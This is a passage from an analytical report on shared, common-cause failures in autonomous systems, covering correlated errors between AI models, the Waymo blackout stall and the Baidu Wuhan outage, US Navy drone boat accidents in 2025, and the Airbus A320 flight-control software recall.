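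Rising correlation would not necessarily mean more joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are then wrong 8.8% of the time, and the second is right in 56% of the cases the first gets wrong. If their successors each err 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong only 3.1% of the time, but the second is right in only 38% of the cases the first gets wrong. A second supplier could therefore become less useful as models improve, even as accidents become rarer.

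### Buying from two suppliers

Buying the second program from a different company is little guarantee that it will avoid the first one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models a buyer chooses matters much more than whether they come from different families.

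Measuring how models differ works somewhat better than relying on the maker's name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended questions, then chose groups of five that wrote as differently as possible. In majority votes on other tests, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

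Ghanem lists things two vendors may still share, including training data, an ancestor model, development tools and the specification. Suppliers of autonomy software may also share a simulator, a map or a government interface.

A second supplier should protect well against faults confined to one company, such as a bad release, a clock error or a hacked update server. It protects much less against failures caused by the situation or the specification, because both programs may then fail for the same reason.

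A machine that runs two programs can detect when they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement by majority vote. The totals from Ron and colleagues imply that two randomly chosen programs would both fail on about 57 inputs per million, compared with 387 for one program. They would also disagree on about 660 inputs per million, and each time the machine would need a safe response. Comparing two programs therefore works best in machines that can safely stop or hold fire.

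### From small programs to driving and targeting

None of these experiments tested driving or targeting software, where using separately written programs could work better or worse than it did in the experiments. The launch program has one correct output for every input, but three driving programs approaching a parked lorry might choose to pass on the left, pass on the right or stop. All three choices could be safe, but none would have a majority, and averaging the two steering commands could send the car into the lorry. Engineers would have to compare something simpler, such as whether the road ahead is clear.

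The million test inputs were also drawn separately at random, whereas real conditions come in clusters. Fog, for example, can cover a whole city for hours. If two suppliers' cars both detect objects poorly in fog, both would fail many times on the same morning.

Driving models, however, may have less in common than language models do. Language models learn from much of the same public text, whereas a carmaker can train on its own recordings and choose its own sensors. This advantage shrinks if two suppliers start from the same public vision model, as NaviBridge started from NVIDIA's. Target-recognition models may have more in common than driving models, because there are few images of rare military vehicles and rival suppliers might have to train on the same ones.

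Nogueira and colleagues consider their contest problems a best case for independent failures, because each problem has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. They argue that failures in real software would probably be less independent. This seems right for two programs that receive the same data, but less so for programs that use different sensors, which the experiments did not test.

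A buyer could test two suppliers' programs by running both on the same recorded scenes and counting joint failures. Such a test could expose a bad combination, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing couldn't establish independence at the level life-critical systems need. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a single machine would have to run for about 114,000 years to fail once on average, and much longer to measure how often two programs fail together.

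## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

The cars in a robotaxi fleet normally run one company's software and depend on that company's servers and staff, so a fleet has even less protection against common failures than separately written programs do. In December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in traffic in San Francisco because their requests for help overwhelmed the staff who answer them. In March 2026, many Baidu cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan because of a system failure that the company has never explained.

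### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

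The problem built up over several hours. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that by evening more cars were reaching junctions without working traffic lights and sending requests, and the assistants fell behind. Cars waited for answers in junctions and traffic lanes.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, more than the whole fleet by Axios' count. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as stops of two minutes or more, so the figure may count some cars more than once.

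At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city needed Waymo's hotline for first responders to get the cars moved, but the hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

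Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the roads. Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Workers had to retrieve 62 cars by Waymo's count and at least 63 by the city's, and first responders moved two cars. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, is more convincing because it accounts for why the cars coped at first and got stuck later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. His assessment is fair, although the rule that made the cars send so many requests was part of the software.

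Waymo has released few figures on its stalled cars. In January it told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan is the largest driverless operating area in China for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads there and could not move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100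 cars were affected. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He told Wang that the doors would open, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The trip, which should have taken 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

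Another passenger saw a message on the screen that the driving system had a fault and help would arrive within five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Nobody had come after ten minutes. The passenger pressed the emergency button, and a customer service agent blamed the network.

These messages are weak evidence of the cause, because recorded messages and customer service agents' answers that evening were probably not based on a diagnosis. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, since a driving software failure was less likely to stop so many at once. An industry source in FintecDaily's report suspects that an unexpected event triggered the cars' safety checks, which stopped them as designed. Both could be right, since a lost connection could have triggered the checks. A faulty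 map or update sent to many cars would also fit what the passengers saw.

An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If only slightly more than 100 stopped, the fault may have affected one server, one software version or one part of the city. But the officer gave 100 as a minimum, so the share could be much larger. Apollo Go also operated in other cities, but accounts of the outage mention stopped cars only in Wuhan, so the fault was probably local.

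Baidu soon stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. According to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), the authorities suspended new robotaxi permits across China in April, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities. The suspension also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not been part of the outage.

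The suspension has since ended, at least in some cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that regulators had finished a safety review of the industry in late June and were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

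Apollo Go had returned to three Wuhan districts by early August, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). In September, FintecDaily found that users completed trips in one district but waited a long time for a car in another. Baidu had still not published the cause or described its repairs.

### A shared trigger and a shared fault

The two stoppages looked alike from the street but need different remedies.

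| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| What the cars had in common | Dark traffic lights, a rule for requesting confirmation, and one pool of assistants | Probably a server or network connection |
| How the stoppage developed | Over several hours | Apparently all at once |
| Published repair | An update that gives the cars information about power cuts | None |
| Would a second company's cars have kept going? | Only if they needed less help at dark junctions | Probably, if they used other servers and networks |

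In San Francisco, the trigger came from outside Waymo's system. Nothing in the system seems to have broken, and each request for confirmation was reasonable by itself. A test with one car at one dark junction would have gone well, because an assistant would have answered within seconds. To find the weakness, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sending requests to a limited staff.

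In Wuhan, if Zhu is right, a part that all the affected cars relied on stopped working. More assistants would not have helped if they could not reach the cars. The remedy would be a second connection or server with a different design, or cars that can get off the road without a connection or server.

A severe earthquake could cause both problems at once by knocking out the traffic lights and the mobile network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and roads blocked by robotaxis.

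### How the queue grows

Suppose 500 cars request help at the same moment and 20 assistants need 30 seconds for each request. Each assistant has 25 cars to deal with, so the last car gets its answer after

500 ÷ 20 × 30 seconds = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes

On an ordinary day, the same 20 assistants could handle 40 requests a minute, and hardly any car would have to wait.

In a blackout, each car also sends a new confirmation request at the next dark junction. Suppose it gets there two minutes after its last request is answered. The assistants release 40 cars a minute, so about 80 cars are moving at any time and the other 420 are waiting. Every car then waits about 10.5 minutes at every dark junction for as long as the blackout lasts.

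The company could hire more assistants, but it would need about 100 instead of 20 to keep up. It could also change the software so that cars request confirmation at only one dark junction in ten. The 500 cars would then send about 25 requests a minute, which 20 assistants could handle. Waymo appears to have used both approaches, since it says it has updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively and improved its staffing for major incidents.

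Cars that block one another make the delay worse. Smith saw robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the blackout, and notes that staff may have to free particular cars first. Suppose five of the 500 cars stand in a line and the assistants answer requests in random order. The last car in the line can't leave until all five have their answers, which takes almost 11 minutes on average, compared with 6.5 minutes for a car with a clear road ahead.

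Waymo is the only large operator in these accounts with a public staffing figure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 answer routine requests.

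If all 1,000 San Francisco cars had each sent one 30-second request, and all 70 assistants had handled only those requests, the last car would have waited about seven minutes. The ambulance's 40-minute delay suggests that requests took longer than 30 seconds, cars sent more than one, or too few assistants were answering. Waymo has not said how many assistants were on duty that night. Jain told the supervisors that the company analyses demand and can add assistants when it rises.

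A city can't estimate the likely queue, because it would also need to know how often cars request help. All seven companies that US senator Edward Markey's office questioned refused to disclose this, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo was one of them, so even its staffing ratio shows little about how close its assistants are to their limit.

Markey's office also objects to overseas assistants because signals take longer to reach them. Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter if the assistants steered the cars, but they only give advice, which the software may reject. Waiting for a free assistant can add minutes during a blackout.

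Hurrying the assistants is also risky. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. An assistant with a long queue has a reason to rush decisions, and approving a car's move through a dark junction too quickly may be worse than approving it late.

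From July 2026, California law requires robotaxi operators to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute hold, but the law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a remote assistant. A company could meet the deadline by moving assistants from answering cars' requests to answering the phone, which would leave more cars standing in the road.

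San Francisco's emergency and fire departments proposed sending their warnings about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software, so that its cars would stay away from emergencies. This would not require extra assistants. Waymo's representative said at the hearing that he could not commit to the proposal.

### Stopping in a traffic lane

Stopping is the natural safe state for a robotaxi because a stationary car has little energy to hurt anyone, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops and what other drivers do. Other drivers can go round it on a quiet street. On an elevated road at night, they may not see it in time, and a passenger who gets out has nowhere safe to stand. A robotaxi stopped across a junction can hold up an ambulance that its sensors never detected.

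Zhu told Wang that the Wuhan cars should ideally have been able to pull over. Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars often do so when they lose contact with their remote assistants. Markey points out in his report that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistants' advice. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as it was for the car that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

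Engineers therefore have to decide what a car must still be able to do when something fails. A car that has lost only its connection still has working cameras, maps and brakes, and could drive slowly to a side street, but one whose sensors are unreliable may have to stop where it is. If the Wuhan cars lost only their connection, stopping in fast traffic was a poor choice of safe state, whatever the cause.

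Smith argues that this should affect how a driverless system is classified. In a Level 4 system, the software handles all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. In a Level 3 system, a person must be ready to take over on request. Smith thinks a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3. The classification matters because a robotaxi's passengers can't take over.

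Even a good fallback is harder to carry out when many cars need it at once. One car can usually find a space at the kerb, but several hundred may not, especially when a blackout has already congested the streets. Waymo had to return its cars to their depots in waves. An operator of a large fleet needs a plan for where all the cars will go, as well as a rule for how each car stops.

### Fewer crashes and larger stoppages

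Waymo can reply that its cars prevent far more harm than they cause. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

Waymo produced these figures itself. It counted its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal government. It estimated the human crash rate from police records, adding an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report. That allowance comes from a national estimate, so it may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo also adjusted the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The rate excludes freeways, where driving conditions are different.

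An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the rate was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher than for humans, based on a small sample. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

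The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is good, but it is of little use for judging stoppages. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. It leaves out the harm when a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, or when two other drivers collide while going round the car.

Even a stoppage that caused crashes would barely change the average. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so at the rates above they have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would. If one blackout a year led to 12 additional injury crashes in a single evening, cancelling out a week of prevented crashes, the yearly reduction would fall from 82% to about 81%. Waymo could truthfully report almost the same safety record, even though one city's hospitals would have received the injured from all 12 crashes within a few hours.

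An average failure rate does not show how many failures happen at once, as the two invented fleets illustrated. Human drivers crash more often than robotaxis, but 1,000 of them would not all stop at dark junctions to wait for the same 70 people to answer. A city can staff its ambulances for crashes spread over the year, but it is much harder to prepare for an evening when crashes and blocked roads happen together.

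On these numbers, withdrawing the cars to prevent another stoppage would probably cause more injuries than it avoided. It makes more sense to repair the weaknesses that the cars share, and to judge a fleet both by its crashes per mile and by how many of its cars have blocked traffic at once and for how long. Waymo publishes detailed crash figures but has withheld much of what the city and state wanted to know about the blockages.

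### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

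A human driver who made these mistakes might lose their licence, but other drivers could keep driving. Waymo's cars run the same driving software, so the department had reason to expect any of them to make the same mistake in a similar construction zone. Its order covered all of them, including cars that had never entered a construction zone.

Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The software is no safer in Texas, even though California has no authority over roads there. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 because of safety problems.

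The restriction was still much narrower than the one in Wuhan, where the whole service stopped. Waymo's cars could continue to use city streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026), and the company planned to continue freeway tests with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). When engineers can tell where a fault matters, they can keep the fleet running elsewhere while they look for a fix.

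Shared software can also let a company repair a fault across its whole fleet. After the blackout, Waymo sent all its cars an update with information about power cuts, so a car in Phoenix could benefit from a failure in San Francisco. No city could retrain all its human drivers so quickly. The shared software is also why the cars had all been following the same rule for requesting confirmation.

A robotaxi recall can consist of a software update, with no visit to a workshop, but a fast repair may not work. The freeway order followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 Waymo vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

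The problem during the blackout was probably easier to fix than the problems in construction zones, because the engineers knew which rule had produced the requests and could change it. Construction zones differ in their cones, signs and lane markings, and crews rearrange them from one night to the next. An update that works in one layout may fail in another, and every car that receives it will have the same flaw.

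## US Navy drone boats that stopped or ran out of control in 2025

In May 2025, seven months before Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco, more than a dozen US Navy drone boats stopped together during an exercise off California. They ran Lattice, the Anduril software that also underlies the Army's new command network. In June, a drone boat running software from L3Harris, another defence company, capsized the boat towing it, and in July a drone boat ran over another that had stalled. Nobody was seriously hurt in either accident. Shared software clearly explains only the first of these three events.

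At the time, the Pentagon was rushing to meet the goal of its Replicator programme, which began in 2023 and was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts* names three companies hired to supply software for coordinating large groups of different machines: Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero.

### What Lattice does

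Lattice combines data from many sensors into one picture and shares it with the people and machines that need it. In 2023 Anduril added Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which coordinates a group of machines once an operator has selected them and given them a job, such as searching an area, intercepting a target or carrying out a strike. According to the company's announcement in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), a single soldier once used it to manage several aircraft that found and destroyed a missile site. A main purpose was to save labour. At the launch, Anduril's strategy chief, Chris Brose, complained of "too many people" in "too many loops" (Defense News, *Anduril unveils software to manage hordes of drones*, 2023).

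Ferguson's *Anduril* lists several other machines that run Lattice, including the Ghost Shark and Dive-LD submarines, a torpedo-like weapon called Copperhead and a seabed sensor carrier called Seabed Sentry. Shane Arnott, who started Anduril's maritime business, told Ferguson they all have "the same level of smarts, regardless of their size". Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, says Lattice is also integrated with more than 100 existing US military systems.

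However, a system "integrated" with Lattice may depend on it much less than one that "runs on" it. A sonar that only sends its contacts to Lattice can keep working if Lattice fails, but a submarine that relies on Lattice for its mission may not. Some boats fall between these two cases. In an October 2026 demonstration off California, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai supplied the ship platform and Anduril supplied the mission software (Naval News, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy*, 2026). Anduril also plans to install Lattice in small boats designed by Kraken, a British maker, and sell them to the US Navy (ASDNews, 2026).

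Ferguson says Lattice is meant for both civilian and military users, but he names only military machines. The May failure is therefore evidence about software that boats share with submarines, aircraft and munitions, but only weak evidence about taxis. Luckey told him that each dollar spent on Lattice "gets multiplied 30 times across all of our products", and Ferguson adds that updates can reach every affected machine almost simultaneously. A mistake in the shared part of the software could spread just as widely.

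### More than a dozen boats adrift

In a May 2025 exercise, the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship when more than a dozen failed to carry out their missions. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, their safe state. As they drifted, they were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The main account is The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025) quotes at length.

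Accounts differ on how many boats stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives "over a dozen", following the Journal. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* shortens the Journal's text, which makes it seem that all 30 boats idled. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that Anduril mentions only "several" that needed towing. The Journal's figure is the most credible, because its reporters had seen the Navy's follow-up report and the higher number comes from the shortened text.

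Even the lower figures, which would mean that 13 of 31 boats stopped, point to a common cause. If each boat independently had a 10% chance of failing during the exercise, which would be a poor record, 13 or more would fail in only about one such exercise in 280,000.

Nobody has published the exact fault. Luckey says in TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) that a boat correctly stopped after receiving a faulty command. In a statement, Anduril blamed a software fault, and sailors who took part blamed the software's configuration. All three accounts could be right. If someone had configured the boats to expect commands in one format and the operators' software sent another, the boats would have correctly rejected them. More than half of the boats may have kept working, so the cause was probably narrower than Lattice as a whole, perhaps a single version,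 settings file or batch of commands.

Allen Ringel, an Anduril vice president, told Ferguson that Lattice links machines through many pathways, so data can still get through if a link breaks or a machine is lost. These extra pathways would not have helped boats that received their inputs and rejected them, and they also make faulty messages more likely to arrive.

Idling was a reasonable response for each boat, since acting on a command it could not accept might have been worse, but it became a problem because so many boats idled at once. A dozen idle boats can occupy every available towboat for hours, much as Waymo's cars occupied its remote assistants. The operators also seem to have had no way to restart the boats remotely. In a war, an enemy who learned which inputs made the boats idle could try to send those inputs.

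### The sailors' warning and Anduril's reply

The Navy told the Journal that it had handled the exercise safely, but in the follow-up report four sailors accused Anduril of continuous safety and security violations and of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected at once and checked.

Anduril replied in an essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". The company considers large exercises the right place for faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It says it fixed the boats' fault before testing resumed. In Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a spokesperson called test failures "a natural – and intentional –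 part" of improving its products. Chief executive Brian Schimpf blamed the bad press on established contractors who "fight dirty", according to Albergotti's *Anduril CEO* (2025).

The argument about testing is sound, because a configuration error that strands a dozen boats off California does far less harm than the same error in a war, and a test with one boat might never have exposed it. The sailors warned of danger if the configuration was not corrected, so if Anduril corrected it, as it says, it removed that danger. But the fix doesn't address their complaints about the company's conduct, and Anduril has not published what it changed or who checked the fix.

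Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* accepts that tests go wrong but argues that Anduril can't advertise its products as ready for battle and then excuse their faults by calling them prototypes. This is a better objection than a count of failures. It matters more for Lattice than for a single drone, because a customer who buys a new machine that runs Lattice may assume that the software has already matured in Anduril's other machines.

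Anduril's essay also cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That depends on whether the boats fail independently or all together. If each of 30 boats has an independent 15% chance of failing on a mission, a commander loses four or five on average and can send a few spares. If a shared fault causes the failures, all 30 boats work on 85 missions out of 100 and all 30 fail on the other 15, along with any spares that run the same software.

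### The towboat that capsized

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a marina near Port Hueneme, California, for another test. The boats were GARCs, five-metre speedboats that BlackSea Technologies builds for the Navy. Some ran Anduril's software and others ran L3Harris's. The boats' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

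Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the fullest account. One of the L3Harris boats went into autonomy mode while still tied to its towboat. The software required it to stay 80 metres away from other objects, and it sped off, slowed, sped up again and swung back and forth across the towboat's path. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned back and sped towards the overturned boat. A second captain steered his vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked the man up about three minutes after the drone first moved.

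The 80-metre rule probably made things worse. In open water, a drone can obey it by moving away and stopping. On a towline shorter than 80 metres, it can't get far enough from the towboat, so it keeps trying to move, and few places in a marina are 80 metres from everything. Neutral was the safe state for a drone under tow, but the rule, which was meant to prevent collisions, took it out of neutral. The rule doesn't explain why the drone then came back, and Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

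Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris says the operator was not its employee. A Navy spokesperson had earlier blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. These may be the same message, but disabling the autonomy lock doesn't necessarily start the engine, so there may have been a second fault. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error and software failures had both contributed, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

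Remote control allowed someone at a safe distance to start the accident. The captain was in danger and could see the problem with the drone sooner and better than anyone on shore, but he had no way to take control of it. Even if the operator on the dock could have stopped it remotely, he would have had only three minutes to notice the problem, identify the drone responsible and send the right command.

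The Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures. The drones received a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The button might have prevented the accident by blocking the message, or the display might have done so by warning the captain. But as Manson describes them, neither would let a captain stop a drone that is already moving. A portable engine cut-off could do that, but it would give an enemy another signal to imitate, so it might be best to enable it only in harbour.

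### One drone boat over another

In July, one of the Pentagon's leading drone boats stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. In *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), The Maritime Executive judged from the pictures that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the other a GARC, which appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

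Much less is public about this accident. Neither account names the autonomy software on either boat, and the GARC can also be operated by remote control, so a person may have been steering it. The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. The pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software caused the collision, because that software controlled only some of the boats and the June accident alone could have prompted the pause. Nobody has published a technical fix.

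Whatever made the Corsair stop, it was safe only as long as other vessels avoided it, like a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane. The people in charge were working on the stalled boat, and nobody seems to have stopped the moving one in time. A rule that halts every drone in the area when one stalls might have prevented the collision, but it would also have let one boat's failure stop the whole group.

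### Would different software have helped?

A second software supplier probably would have helped in May. If half of the boats had run L3Harris's software, that half should have kept working despite a fault in Lattice or its configuration, unless the error was in orders that both programs received.

The July collision may be an argument for sharing more. If both boats had reported their position and condition through one data layer, the GARC could have received a warning that the Corsair had stopped. Lattice can do something like this. In a 2026 exercise, it helped give Navy operators a live feed of every vessel in the area, above and below the surface (Seapower, 2026). The GARC would still need to detect obstacles by itself, because a fishing boat or a drifting container won't report to Lattice.

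Changing suppliers would not have prevented the June accident if a mistaken message could also remove the other company's lock. The accident involved one boat, but the same error could become a common-cause failure in a larger system. L3Harris (2024) was developing software to operate hundreds or thousands of machines at once, and an operator who sent the wrong message to a whole group could unlock all of them. The new button is a good safeguard against this if only a person at the boat can press it.

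Manson also reports that the rival companies began sharing safety lessons after the accident. Lessons from one company's accident can now improve another's boats, which is part of the benefit of a shared stack, without all the boats running the same code.

The Navy has since put the GARC to more dangerous use. In June 2025, according to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. By March 2026 GARCs were patrolling in the conflict with Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, although the Navy was still having trouble with them in tests. In July the Navy confirmed the boat's first live-fire exercise, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). Idling is a less obvious safe state for an armed boat than it was off California, because an enemy could tow the boat away before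 the Navy did.

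## The Airbus A320 software recall and how aviation guards against shared faults

Unlike a drone boat, an airliner cannot stop and wait for help when its software fails. Sommerville (2004) points out that a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands, has no fail-safe state in the air. Its designers therefore try to ensure that no single fault can disable all the flight computers. In October 2025 these precautions failed to guard against a fault in one software version, and at the end of November Airbus and the regulators grounded thousands of aircraft until mechanics had removed it.

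### From one pitch-down to 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

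The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. A single high-energy particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, says Airbus used a simulator containing real aircraft parts and ruled out every other explanation it considered. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says a software update had introduced the weakness. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update, version L104, was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

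The particle was probably a cosmic ray rather than one from the Sun, as SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was under way that day. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so airlines could not have avoided the hazard by watching solar forecasts.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), also issued on 28 November, required airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. It took effect at the end of the following day and allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The response to a drop of 100 feet was so drastic because, in the worst case, the fault could cause an elevator movement that might exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

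For most aircraft, the repair meant returning to the previous software version, L103+. American Airlines expected this to take about two hours for each of its 340 affected aircraft, according to *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*, a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, estimated three hours of work per aircraft and a total labour cost of $140,250 for about 550 US aircraft. About 900 older aircraft needed new computers, according to the BBC. Avianca, a Colombian airline with more than 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel before 9 December.

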